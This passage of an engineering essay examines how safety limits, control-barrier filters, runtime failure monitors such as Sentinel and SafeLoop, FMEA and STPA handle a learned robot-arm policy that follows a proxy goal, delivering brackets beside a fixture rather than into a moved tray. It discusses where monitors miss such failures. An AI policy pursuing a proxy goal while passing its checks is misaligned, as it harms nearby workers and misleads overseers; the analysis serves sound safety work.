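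If nobody moves the slow zone, the arm that follows the fixture happens to be safe, and an arm that correctly followed the tray would be dangerous.

Tool data can go wrong in the same way. Many collaborative arms estimate contact force from their joints after subtracting the weight of the load stored in their settings. If the stored load is a 2 kg bracket and the policy picks up a 5 kg casting, the estimate can be off by about 30 N. This is a realistic error, because vision-language-action models have often picked up the wrong object in experiments.

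The defender replies that the speed limit should assume the worst case everywhere. With the sharp edge exposed, the limit would be 0.02 m/s over the whole bench, and the arm would take 30 seconds to move 60 cm. Enclosing the edge raises the limit to 0.15 m/s and cuts the time to 4 seconds. Allowing for a 5 kg load lowers the limit only slightly, to 0.13 m/s. People lean over benches, so the integrator also has to consider body parts more delicate than a hand.

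Once the integrator has set safety limits for the worst-case location, load and body part, the policy's goal no longer affects how hard the arm can hit someone.

### Harm without a hard contact

The weakest premise is that the limits bound every way the robot can hurt someone. Contact limits restrict force and pressure, but some injuries can occur with very little of either.

Suppose the brackets come out of an oven at 150 °C. Even a light touch burns a hand, and the severity depends on the bracket's temperature and how long the contact lasts. Slowing the arm doesn't prevent the burn and may prolong the contact. Sharp edges are a partial exception, because pressure limits cover an edge that presses on the skin, but they poorly predict the cut from an edge that slides across it.

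The arm can also cause an injury after it has moved away. Suppose someone moves the fixture to the end of the bench, and the policy starts setting brackets down so they hang halfway over the edge. Speed, force and distance all stay within their limits. Twenty minutes later, a worker's sleeve catches a bracket, and it falls 90 cm onto their foot. It lands with about 18 joules of energy, roughly 34 times what the contact formula allows for a brief blow to the hand. The comparison is crude, because a foot in a safety shoe can withstand more than a hand, but no safety function on the arm limits this energy.

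The same problem affects one of ISO's examples of machine learning that has no effect on safety, a packaging robot that decides how to load items of different sizes onto a pallet. Those decisions may not affect the safety of people outside the robot's fence during loading, but once the pallet leaves the cell, it can topple onto whoever moves it if it was badly stacked.

Speed and force limits also don't prevent the robot from dropping a load, because opening the gripper is an ordinary command that they don't restrict. The defender could add a safety function that keeps the gripper closed unless it is over the tray. The safety controller would then need the tray's location, so the designers would be writing the intended goal into the safety function. That may be a good idea, but the defender could no longer claim that safety does not depend on the goal.

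Other remedies work wherever the policy delivers the brackets, so the team doesn't need to know the policy's goal to use them. A raised lip around the bench catches misplaced brackets, a cooling step prevents burns, and a sensor can check that something is supporting the load before the gripper opens. But a team would install these only after considering that the policy might put a bracket in the wrong place, and identifying that possibility is the job of hazard analysis.

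### How a safety filter changes a command

A safety filter is a more flexible alternative to fixed limits. It is a program that sits between the policy and the motors and changes unsafe commands as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, which *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes as computationally fast and minimally invasive.

The designer first chooses a function $h$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary of safety. Suppose the arm moves along a straight line toward a hand that is keeping still, and $s$ is the gap between them in meters. To keep the gap above 10 cm, the designer sets $h = s - 0.10$. The filter then solves a small optimization problem at every step:

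$$\min_u\,(u - u_{\text{policy}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

$u_{\text{policy}}$ is the approach speed the policy commands, $u$ is the speed the filter passes on, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the arm may use up its remaining margin. The gap $h$ shrinks at speed $u$, so $dh/dt = -u$ and the constraint becomes $u \le \alpha h$. With $\alpha = 2$ per second and a constant command of 0.40 m/s, the filter does the following.

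| Gap to the hand | Remaining margin $h$ | Highest permitted speed | Speed passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 m | 0.50 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| 0.30 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.12 m | 0.02 m | 0.04 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter does not change the command until the gap is 30 cm, then slows the arm more as the gap closes. In this idealized model, the margin shrinks exponentially and never becomes negative. If the hand moves toward the arm at speed $w$, the constraint becomes $u \le \alpha h - w$. At a gap of 15 cm and a hand speed of 0.2 m/s, the highest permitted speed is −0.1 m/s, so the arm has to back away.

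In two or three dimensions, the nearest safe command is often a sideways movement. VLAs output actions in short batches, and *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) describes a filter that adjusts each batch as a whole. On a physical robot, the filter steered the arm around a bottle and let it finish the task.

Safety filters are the best case for the view that independent limits make the policy's goal irrelevant, because their calculations don't use that goal. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) notes that safety filters can in theory correct any policy. In the bracket cell, the filter would stop the bracket 10 cm short of the coworker's hand even though the policy is aiming for the spot where the hand is.

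The filter needs the hand's position, which usually comes from cameras and software that lack the rated reliability of a safety function. Some filters also allow exceptions. The general form that *LIBERO-Safety* gives includes a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the constraint, with a penalty, when it can't find a command that satisfies the constraint.

The filter also protects only against the hazards that $h$ measures. Leaving a bracket over the edge of the bench doesn't change the gap to a hand, so the filter passes the command unchanged. If a bottle is in the way, the filter will steer the arm around it, but the arm will still go to the wrong place.

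When a hazard is hard to write as a formula, designers can try to learn $h$ from camera images. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* shows a learned filter that prevented a robot from spilling the contents of a bag but also stopped it from lifting the bag. This is partly because a filter trained on yes-or-no safety labels doesn't learn to distinguish the safer of two actions until the last moment. The paper proposes training on a smoother measure of the safety margin.

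### Monitors that watch for failure

A runtime monitor estimates whether something is going wrong while the robot works and, if so, triggers a response such as a stop. It can detect failures that nobody knows how to write as a constraint, but its estimates usually depend on the data used to train or calibrate it.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a monitor called Sentinel with two detectors. One looks for erratic behavior. The policy plans several actions ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again, so successive plans overlap. The detector adds up the disagreement in the overlaps:

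$$\eta = \sum_{i} D\!\left(q_i^{\text{old}},\, q_i^{\text{new}}\right)$$

Here $q_i^{\text{old}}$ and $q_i^{\text{new}}$ are the probability distributions that the earlier and later plans give for the same future actions, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. Sentinel raises an alarm if $\eta$ exceeds a threshold set using successful runs. The threshold guarantees a low rate of false alarms on similar runs, but it doesn't guarantee a low rate of missed failures.

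The fixture-following policy would probably pass this test easily. At every step it plans to go beside the fixture, so its plans agree with each other. Agia and colleagues recognize this problem and give the example of a policy that confidently puts an object in the wrong place. Their other detector gives a video of the robot and a description of the task to a vision-language model, which judges whether the robot is making progress. In their tests, the two detectors together caught over 97% of failures.

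The vision-language model compares the robot's behavior with the intended goal, so it could in principle detect that the bracket is heading away from the tray. But GPT-4o, the model used in the study, took an average of 14 seconds to respond, and an arm moving at 0.15 m/s covers 60 cm in 4 seconds. Newer models may be faster, but the design is still based on the assumption that failures of this kind don't need urgent intervention. That assumption is reasonable when the only consequence is a misplaced object, but not when a coworker's hand is underneath.

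*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which also presents Sentinel, acknowledges that the system detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them, and that its two failure categories may not cover every failure.

### SafeLoop

*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to predict hazards early enough to avoid them. The system wraps around a VLA without changing it.

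A risk predictor, built on a small vision-language model, takes as input the last three camera frames, the robot's joint positions, the instruction and the proposed action. It predicts body hazards (collisions, uncontrolled movement and getting stuck) and object hazards (drops, topples and disturbing an object that isn't part of the task). For each kind, it estimates the probability of a hazard within a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, and the time until the hazard occurs as a fraction of that horizon. If the horizon were 40 steps and the arm was going to drop a cup in 10, the correct outputs would be a probability of 1 and a time of 0.25.

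About once per second, another network uses these estimates to select whether to continue, save the current position as a safe waypoint, or roll back. In a rollback, the robot retreats along a collision-checked path to a saved waypoint, and the VLA then generates new actions. Many VLAs choose actions partly at random, so the next attempt may go differently.

Lou and colleagues ran each version on 24 simulated LIBERO tasks, 16 times per task. The results for π0 were:

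| Version | Completed the task | Runs with a body hazard | Runs with an object hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| New action without retreating | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
| Rollback at fixed risk thresholds | 58.3% | 7.3% | 8.9% |
| Full SafeLoop | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

SafeLoop cut both kinds of hazard by about three quarters without reducing task success. Retreating mattered most for body hazards, because an arm wedged against something may not get free by moving differently. Simply halting at a predicted hazard reduced task success to nearly zero. The newer π0.5 had fewer body hazards to begin with, and SafeLoop lowered them from 8.3% to 3.6%.

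An earlier failure detector called SAFE, combined with backtracking, had slightly fewer body hazards than SafeLoop (4.4%) but more object hazards (9.9%). Its risk score often rose only after the object had fallen.

SafeLoop was also tested on physical arms that folded cloth, stacked cups and put a toy in a drawer, with 25 runs of each task. Its predictor was retrained on labeled images of the real scenes, but its decision network was kept from simulation. Hazards fell by about 78% on average, and success stayed at the level of the unmodified policy.

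These results are strong for collisions and for drops, which contact limits miss entirely. But Lou and colleagues distinguish hazards from ordinary task failures, so a bracket set down neatly in the wrong place, such as on bare bench, would not trigger a rollback. A bracket approaching a hand might count as an impending collision, but only if the predictor's training data included similar cases. New kinds of hazard need new labeled examples.

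Even a correct warning might only delay the accident. Rollback works by giving a partly random policy another chance, but the fixture-following policy goes beside the fixture on every attempt. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that deterministic failures may repeat and that a rollback cannot undo irreversible changes. Their "safe" waypoints are positions with low predicted risk, not formally guaranteed to be safe.

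The next table compares how these safeguards would respond when the arm moves smoothly to the wrong place.

| Safeguard | Bracket goes to bare bench | Bracket goes to a coworker's hand |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and force limits | No response | Limit the injury if set for a trapped hand at that spot |
| Distance-based safety filter | No response | Stops or diverts the arm if it detects the hand |
| Sentinel's check for erratic plans | No response | No response |
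| Sentinel's vision-language model | May detect the mistake, probably after delivery | May detect the mistake, probably too late |
| SafeLoop | No response | May retreat if its training covered similar collisions |

A bracket misplaced on the bare bench with nobody nearby reveals the wrong goal before anyone is hurt, but most of these safeguards do not detect it. A simple camera that checks each finished delivery against the tray's position would catch the error. This check could take several seconds, unlike one that must prevent contact.

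### When stopping is itself a hazard

Stopping is usually safe for a bolted-down arm, but it may not be if a hand is already trapped under the gripper or if the gripper needs power to hold its load. For example, if the bracket cell used a vacuum gripper, cutting all power could release the bracket. The defender can answer both exceptions with better design, such as a brake release to free the hand and a gripper that a spring holds closed.

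The question is harder to answer for a legged robot, which falls over if its motors lose power while it is standing. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes a compromise on an earlier Digit, whose motors keep their power after someone presses the emergency stop until the robot can come to rest without falling. Engineers call this a category 1 stop; a category 0 stop cuts power immediately. The same Digit has a safety controller that meets performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. During a category 1 stop, the robot still depends on working motors and balance control to avoid falling.

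Agility's earlier Digit robots worked behind physical barriers. The Digit 5, announced in September 2026, is meant to work near people without barriers. Agility's chief business officer gives the commercial reason in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), saying that a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with plexiglass walls. The Digit 5 can carry about 50 pounds (23 kg), up from 35.

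When a person comes near, the Digit 5 moves out of the way, stands still or sits down. The response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects, according to Agility's technology chief, quoted in Tangermann (2026), *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. The robot also gives visual and audible signals before it moves. Sitting makes sense because a seated robot has a much shorter distance to fall. Even so, Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable and a bigger safety risk near people than similar machines on wheels.

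A defender of the argument can propose sitting down instead of cutting the power as the safe response, but sitting takes time and floor space, and whether it is safe depends on where the robot is. A humanoid that has learned to follow a painted line instead of going to its assigned shelf might walk into a forklift lane. If it sits down there because a worker approaches, a forklift driver may have to swerve. The integrator could confine the robot to areas where sitting is always safe, which would again make safety independent of the robot's goal but would keep the robot out of many useful places.

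ISO has not yet published a standard specific to such robots. The planned one, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation (stage 30.20), so further drafts and votes remain before publication. DIN lists a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt it as a European standard. An IEEE study group has separately called for stability measures, test methods and standards for how robots should behave when they fall, according to The Robot Report.

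The draft of Part 1 covers the robot itself. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integrating robots into applications, which would normally cover the workpiece and the layout. Part 1 also excludes hazards from dangerous loads such as molten metal or acids. So even after ISO publishes Part 1, a factory will still need its own analysis of what the robot carries and where it might put the load.

### What the limits cover and what they leave

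Independent limits can restrict how fast the arm moves, how hard it presses and which areas it enters, whatever the policy's goal. They address some of the most serious ways a robot arm can injure someone. In the bracket cell, enclosing the sharp edge and limiting the arm to 0.15 m/s across the whole bench would protect the coworker's hand more than research into whether the policy follows the fixture or the tray.

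Independent safety limits do not cover burns, slicing cuts, dropped loads or objects left where they can fall later. They also do not ensure that the robot stops in a safe place. In all these cases, the harm depends on what the robot is carrying and where it goes, and a policy with the wrong goal can change both.

Hazard analysis therefore still has to find these other harms and check every zone, load and stopping place for assumptions about where the arm will go. An integrator who sets a slow zone around the tray has made such an assumption, even if the safety controller that enforces the zone has never failed.

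## Failure mode and effects analysis applied to a learned policy

The most likely method for finding these remaining harms is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Haggy, Philip and colleagues call it probably the most frequently used method that starts from the details of a system and works upward, in *Safety Assessment of Human-Robot Collaborations Using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*. The US military developed FMEA in 1949 and Ford later adapted it for cars, according to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018).

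### How an FMEA works

A team begins by listing the system's parts, such as the camera and the gripper, or its functions, such as seeing the bench and holding the bracket. For each one, the team writes down its failure modes, the ways it could fail to do what is required of it. Each failure mode gets a row in a table, where the team records what could cause it, what effects it would have and which existing controls would prevent or catch it.

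The team then gives each row three ratings from 1 to 10, for severity ($S$), occurrence ($O$) and detection ($D$). The detection scale runs the opposite way from what its name suggests, because 10 means that nobody could detect the failure in advance. Haggy and colleagues call it "undetectability" to avoid this confusion. The product of the ratings is the risk priority number:

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

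The team deals with the rows that have the highest numbers first, for example by redesigning a part or adding a sensor.

Three rows for the bracket cell could look like this.

| Function | Failure mode | Cause | Worst effect | What has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the policy the bench as it is now | The camera image freezes | Loose data cable | The arm hits a hand that arrived after the image froze | The cable |
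| Hold the bracket | The bracket slips out of the gripper | Worn finger pads | The bracket lands on a foot | The finger pads |
| Put the bracket in the tray | The arm delivers to the wrong place | The policy's goal is the spot beside the fixture | The sharp edge pins a hand to the bench | Nothing |

A technician can fix the frozen image with a new cable and the slipping gripper with new pads. Even replacing the whole arm would not fix the wrong delivery, because a new arm running the same network would go to the same spot.

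### The trouble with multiplying ratings

The ratings put failures in order, but multiplying them is hard to justify. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) explains that a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different products, and very different problems can share one. Suppose a defect makes a car dangerous without warning and affects about one car in three, but engineers have a fairly good chance of catching it before production. Its number is 10 × 9 × 4 = 360. An equally common cosmetic flaw that nobody can catch at the design stage gets 4 × 9 × 10, also 360.

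Wheeler recommends keeping the three ratings separate and sorting by severity, then by occurrence and then by detection. With the car industry's newer FMEA handbook, teams look up the three ratings together in a table, so that a high severity "cannot be multiplied away", according to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*. Wheeler is scathing about multiplying the ratings but still thinks going through an FMEA before production is better than doing nothing, because it may turn up something the team has overlooked.

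### Camera faults

FMEA works well on a learned policy when the fault is in something the policy depends on. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied two failure modes of a robot's camera. In a blackout, the policy receives an all-black image. In a freeze, it keeps receiving the image from the moment the fault began.

The experiments tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T, on simulated LIBERO tasks. Each robot had a scene camera viewing the table and a wrist camera near the gripper. Each fault affected one camera at a time, starting either at the beginning of a task or after the gripper had closed. Each policy had versions trained with and without proprioception, the robot's own readings of its position and gripper. The physical measurements used 150 trials for every combination.

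The results for π0.5 with proprioception, when the wrist camera failed at the start, were:

| Wrist camera | Completed the task | Moved another object more than 2 cm | Sustained contact force above 100 N | Exceeded a joint speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Frozen | 0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

Both faults ruin the task, but a frozen image has much more violent effects, so an FMEA team should list the two faults in separate rows and give the frozen image a higher severity.

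Dropped objects showed a different pattern. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, π0.5 without proprioception dropped the object in 28.7% of trials with a black image and 6.7% with a frozen one. GR00T without proprioception dropped it in 42.7% and 6.7%. With proprioception, the drop rates with a black image fell to 4.0% for π0.5 and 6.7% for GR00T, and the differences between black and frozen images were too small to be sure of. A team could reasonably record proprioception as an existing control against drops.

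The study also suggests where to put a detector. With a frozen wrist camera, the arm's commands pointed in almost exactly the normal direction for the first second, but between 2.5 and 4 seconds into the task their direction was essentially unrelated to the normal one. A monitor of the arm's motion would miss the fault during that first second, whereas a counter on the camera's frames could detect almost immediately that no new image had arrived.

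Tests on a physical arm, which had to put a block in a bowl, partly confirmed the simulation results. In ten trials per condition, π0.5 with proprioception succeeded every time with working cameras, 9 times with a black scene camera, 5 times with a frozen scene camera and never with a faulty wrist camera. In two of the nine successes with the black scene camera, the arm also touched something it shouldn't have. In simulation, a frozen image tended to push joints toward their limits, but this did not happen consistently on the physical arm.

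Fixes for camera faults need to be checked for new risks as well as for task success. Suh and colleagues replaced the faulty camera's input inside the network with an average taken from normal training images. When the scene camera's image was black, this raised π0.5's success rate from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of trials in which it disturbed other objects also rose, from 6.7% to 13.3%. They suggest that the arm had disturbed fewer objects before the fix because the black image made it move less.

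Faults like a frozen camera suit FMEA because an engineer can name them in advance, cause them deliberately and count the outcomes. Moving the tray is the equivalent test for the wrong delivery. It is even easier than freezing a camera, but someone has to think of trying it.

### Whether anything has to fail

Arguably, FMEA cannot account for a proxy goal, because analysts use it to find things that stop doing what they should, and the fixture-following policy does what its training rewarded. Zeller likewise holds in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* that looking for potential failures is not enough for such systems, and that analysts must also consider weaknesses in the algorithms.

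A team's list of possible causes can also leave out the proxy goal. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) reduces the causes of a faulty prediction to hardware failure, an unstable model and improper input. None of these applies in the bracket cell, where the hardware works, the network reliably picks the same spot, and the camera sends a sharp and accurate picture of the bench.

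The argument is strong against an FMEA that lists parts. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a paper on the functional safety standard for cars, that a network trained to go directly from sensor data to commands no longer has distinct software units. Retraining may change any structure an engineer finds inside the network. A parts list for the bracket cell would have one entry for the whole policy, and the obvious failure modes would be that it crashes or responds too late.

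But Salay and colleagues also give the best reply, which is that machine learning faults, however unusual, can cause only one type of failure, "an incorrect output for some input", and ordinary software fails in the same way. An FMEA that lists functions can include any such output. For example, if the function is to put the bracket in the tray, an arm that puts it elsewhere has failed even if every part works.

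This reply seems right if the team writes down what the robot is for. Salay and colleagues warn that a training set is not a specification, because it is necessarily incomplete. If the team described the function as "deliver brackets as demonstrated", delivering to the spot beside the fixture would arguably still be correct. *Beyond the ML Model*, a study that applied FMEA to the development of image generators, similarly found that results can differ drastically with the chosen scope.

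FMEA can represent the hazard, but "incorrect output for some input" is true of nearly every learned policy, so the description is useful only when the team specifies both the input and the output. This is manageable for a road-sign classifier, which has a fixed list of possible answers. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) uses FMEA to rank such mistakes, for example reading a 60 km/h limit as 120. It is harder for a robot working at a bench, because the possible layouts can't be listed in the same way. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* describes the same difficulty for driverless vehicles, where analysts struggle to find even a representative set of scenes for judging a failure's effects.

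A team that didn't know about the proxy goal might well think of the moved tray. "Tray out of position" is an obvious cause to write beside "delivers to the wrong place", and for a programmed arm it would go straight into the table. With a learned policy, the team would probably write it down and then add "camera locates the tray" as the existing control. The method would lead them to the right question, but they would answer it wrongly because they were mistaken about what the policy had learned.

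### Rating the wrong delivery

That belief then determines the ratings. The ones below are invented, like the cell, but they show how far the number can move.

| Row | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen camera | 8 | 3 | 2 | 48 |
| Slipping gripper | 7 | 4 | 3 | 84 |
| Wrong place, as rated by a team that believes the policy follows the tray | 8 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
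| Wrong place, as rated by a team that knows it follows the fixture and that the tray has moved | 8 | 10 | 9 | 720 |

The same failure ranks last or first depending on what the team believes. Sorting by severity before anything else partly fixes this, because the wrong delivery would then rank second, just below the frozen camera, even with the mistaken team's ratings.

The occurrence rating for the wrong delivery would be hard to settle even with better data, because the failure rate is the share of deliveries made with the tray moved, which depends on what people will do with the bench. For worn finger pads, a team can look up how long pads last.

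The medical analysis rates occurrence in numerical bands, from "failure unlikely", for frequencies below 0.01%, to "failures inevitable", above 5%. If the cell runs steadily for 250 eight-hour days a year, 0.01% of its deliveries take 12 minutes and 5% take twelve and a half days. The rating could therefore go from the bottom of the scale to nearly the top if someone moves a tray for two working weeks instead of a few minutes. The policy's developer cannot know which it will be. After retraining, even a good record from the old version is little evidence of how the new one will perform.

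Detection has a similar problem. The acceptance test can't catch this failure on the original bench. During operation, a controller that checks only for a firm grip, a smooth path and an open gripper at the end would log this failure as a successful delivery. *I-FailSense* (2025) notes that most existing studies of failure detection instead target control errors, which show up as incorrect motions or a lack of precision.

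A person would notice the failure more readily than the controller, since anyone who looks at the bench can see a bracket lying outside the tray. A detection rating of 10 would therefore be too pessimistic. But the coworker's hand may be in that spot on the first delivery after the tray moves, and then people would learn of the failure only from the injury.

A cautious team could treat both ratings as unknown and enter 10 for each until it has moved the tray and watched what happens. This is sensible for one row, but if the team did it for every wrong output it could imagine, the table would fill with high numbers and no longer help it decide what to work on.

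### Versions for machine learning

Several groups have adapted FMEA to learned systems, some by changing the list of failures and others by changing what the team analyzes.

CFMEA, an early version specific to classification, identifies failure modes and risk levels in the perception models of self-driving cars, according to *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021).

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) cover AI more broadly. Their table lists each failure mode's typical causes, the signals that could reveal it and possible controls, but no ratings for severity, occurrence or detection. They recognize that a system can take a wrong action without any component seeming to have failed. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

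Pan and colleagues count shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an incidental feature of its training data, among the ways a model can fail. The closest entry in their table is "brittleness", with reliance on surface cues as one cause. They suggest watching for a large change in output after a small change in input, such as a rephrased instruction. The fixture-following policy would instead keep the same destination when the tray moves, so a test for brittleness could make it look robust. The table also includes errors on "sentinel cases", which is a more promising signal. If these are fixed test cases that a team repeats regularly, one of them could have the tray at the far end of the bench.

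*Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) instead analyzes the process that produces the model. It adapts process FMEA, which manufacturers use to find out how each production step could go wrong, to eleven steps from requesting data to analyzing feedback after deployment. The template is prefilled with failure modes, causes and recommended practices, and uses guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little".

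This solves the problem of the row in which nothing has failed. The trained policy may work as built, but the data collection step failed because every demonstration had the tray in the same place. The template also includes a warning that an unrepresentative test set can give a false sense of reliability, which applies to the acceptance test.

The template is less certain to make a team notice the tray. Its remedy for incomplete data is to collect "diverse and representative" samples, and a team whose demonstrations vary in everything except the tray's position could honestly say it had done that. A column for things that stayed the same in every demonstration would probably help more than another general reminder about diversity.

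Schmitt and colleagues (2025) left it to future work to show the method's benefits in an applied example. A follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), adds an initial step for defining the problem and analyzing hazards in the whole system, and another for constructing reward signals or the correct answers used in training. It also provides rating criteria for machine learning, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous. It illustrates these additions with applications to self-driving vehicles and a humanoid robot. These examples show that engineers can use the method, but they are weaker evidence of its benefits than a comparison between teams that used it and teams that didn't.

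### Applications to collaborative robots

Haggy and colleagues applied FMEA to a robot that helps a person assemble toy trucks. They combined it with bow-tie analysis, which diagrams the causes of an unwanted event on one side and its consequences on the other. Their examples of hazards from the robot are mechanical failure, software bugs and inadequate maintenance. A wrong delivery would have to count as a software bug, which they describe as an error that could make the robot perform unintended actions. But in the bracket cell, the wrong delivery doesn't come from a faulty line of code.

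They judged the combination promising based on this one case. *Exploring a Cobot Risk Assessment Approach Combining FMEA and PRAT* (2022) proposes an eight-step procedure because ISO/TS 15066 lists common hazards without guiding users through the assessment. An FMEA template for collaborative robots followed in June 2026.

Outside traditional safety-critical fields such as self-driving cars, hazard analysis has seen limited use in practice, and studies have largely discussed how it could apply to machine learning, according to Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*. They attribute the slow adoption to the time the methods take and to developers' lack of safety training.

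Measuring the benefit for a case like the bracket cell would not be difficult. Researchers could give several engineering teams the cell's description and demonstrations, have half the teams use an FMEA template, and count how many teams in each group ask to see the robot work with the tray in a different place.

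## System-theoretic process analysis applied to a learned policy

Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for ways that control of a system could become inadequate, so it also covers accidents in which every part works, which an FMEA can miss because it starts from what could fail. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut off the descent engines when sensors on the legs detected touchdown. Unfolding the legs caused the sensors to produce a false signal, and the software treated it as a landing and shut off the engines 40 meters above the surface. The false signal was normal for those sensors, but it was missing from the software's requirements.

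On this view, accidents happen when a system's controllers don't keep its behavior within safe limits. A controller can be a computer, a person or an organization. Broken parts are only one of several reasons control can be inadequate.

### From losses to unsafe commands

The analysis starts with losses, which for the bracket cell might be an injury, a damaged bracket and a stopped production line. The team then lists the hazards that could lead to them:

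- H1: The cell lowers a bracket outside the tray.
- H2: The cell drops a bracket.
- H3: The cell presses on a person harder than the contact limits allow.

Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, so H1 becomes "the cell must lower brackets only into the tray". Leveson and Thomas also recommend constraints for when a hazard occurs anyway, such as "if a bracket lands outside the tray, the cell must detect this and stop". A team that wrote this second constraint would need a way to check finished deliveries.

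The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram that places each controller above whatever it controls. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. For the bracket cell, the diagram would contain roughly the following.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Development team | Demonstrations, retraining, release of a new network | Training loss, acceptance test results |
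| Technician | Bench layout, start and stop | View of the bench, count of finished brackets |
| Learned policy | Arm movements, opening and closing the gripper | Camera images, joint positions |
| Safety controller | Speed limit, protective stop | Measured joint speeds and positions |

The fixture does not appear in this table, which is normal for the method because a control structure doesn't usually show physical relationships such as how close two objects are. The control structure shows that the policy receives camera images, but not which objects in those images determine where the arm goes.

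The team then considers four ways each command could lead to a hazard. For the command to lower the bracket, the results could be as follows.

| Problem | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Command missing | The policy does not lower the bracket before opening the gripper above the tray | H2 |
| Command present | The policy lowers the bracket when the gripper is not above the tray | H1 |
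| Wrong timing | The policy lowers the bracket before the worker's hand has left the tray | H3 |
| Wrong duration | The policy keeps lowering the bracket after it has touched something | H3 |

The second row describes the accident in the bracket cell. As with the hazard, a team could write it without suspecting the fixture, because they only have to specify the context in which the command is unsafe. Leveson and Thomas insist that this context be the actual state of the system. A controller's incorrect model of that state is a possible cause of the unsafe command, and the team looks for causes in the next step.

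The team would also find it hard to dismiss this row, because STPA assigns no occurrence rating at this step that a mistaken belief could lower. STPA is a worst-case method, and analysts keep an unsafe control action on the list even when an existing safeguard should handle it.

### Why the arm goes to the wrong place

In the last step, the team writes loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about. Leveson and Thomas give four groups of causes. The controller may break down physically, for example by losing power. Another controller may give it an unsafe command. Its process model, meaning what it takes to be true of the thing it controls, may be wrong. Or its control algorithm, the procedure by which it chooses commands, may be inadequate. (Other scenarios cover safe commands that the arm carries out badly.)

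The loss scenario for the bracket cell could read:

A technician moves the tray 40 cm along the bench, and a coworker rests a hand where the tray had been, beside the fixture. The policy lowers the next bracket toward the hand because the tray stood beside the fixture in every demonstration and training did not favor following the tray over following the fixture.

STPA can therefore represent the hazard even when no part is broken. It is harder to decide which group of causes the scenario belongs to, and the choice affects the remedy.

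Two simple programmed controllers show the difference. As before, $p$ is the position of the tray, $f$ the position of the fixture and $d$ the offset between them in training. Let $\hat p$ be the controller's estimate of $p$, and $g$ the place where it sends the bracket.

$$\text{Controller A:}\quad \hat p = f + d,\quad g = \hat p \qquad\qquad \text{Controller B:}\quad \hat p = p,\quad g = f + d$$

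Controller A has a faulty process model. It infers the tray's position from the fixture, then delivers to that position, as it should. Controller B has a correct process model but a faulty control algorithm, since it locates the tray and delivers beside the fixture anyway. Both send the bracket to $f + d$, so watching deliveries can't distinguish them. Replacing the estimate $\hat p$ with a reading from a position sensor on the tray would fix A but not B, because B's estimate was already correct.

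A programmer can tell program A from program B by reading the code. A trained network has no variable labeled "tray position", so there may be no definite answer to whether the bracket policy is more like A or B. Experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues on π0.5 suggest that both faults occur. The network located the moved wine bottle, but the arm mostly went elsewhere, which resembles B. The network failed to locate the barbecue sauce, which is closer to A. Few STPA teams could run such experiments on a network's internals.

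Some robot controllers have a process model that people can read. *Decision Making with STPA through Markov Decision Process* (Zacharaki, Kostavelis and Dokas, 2021) turns the results of an STPA into a decision-making program for human-robot collaboration and tests it in simulation. The program keeps a probability for each possible state of the workspace, updates the probabilities after every observation and chooses actions that lead toward safer states. An engineer could read these probabilities to see which states the controller treats as likely. However, the designer has to list the states in advance, so the program could not represent a moved tray if the list had no state for it.

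For the bracket policy, "inadequate control algorithm" is probably the safer label. Leveson and Thomas use it to cover flawed implementations of a specified algorithm, and a network that delivers the bracket beside the fixture is a flawed implementation of "put the bracket in the tray". The label also doesn't imply that the policy needs a better camera, which might not help.

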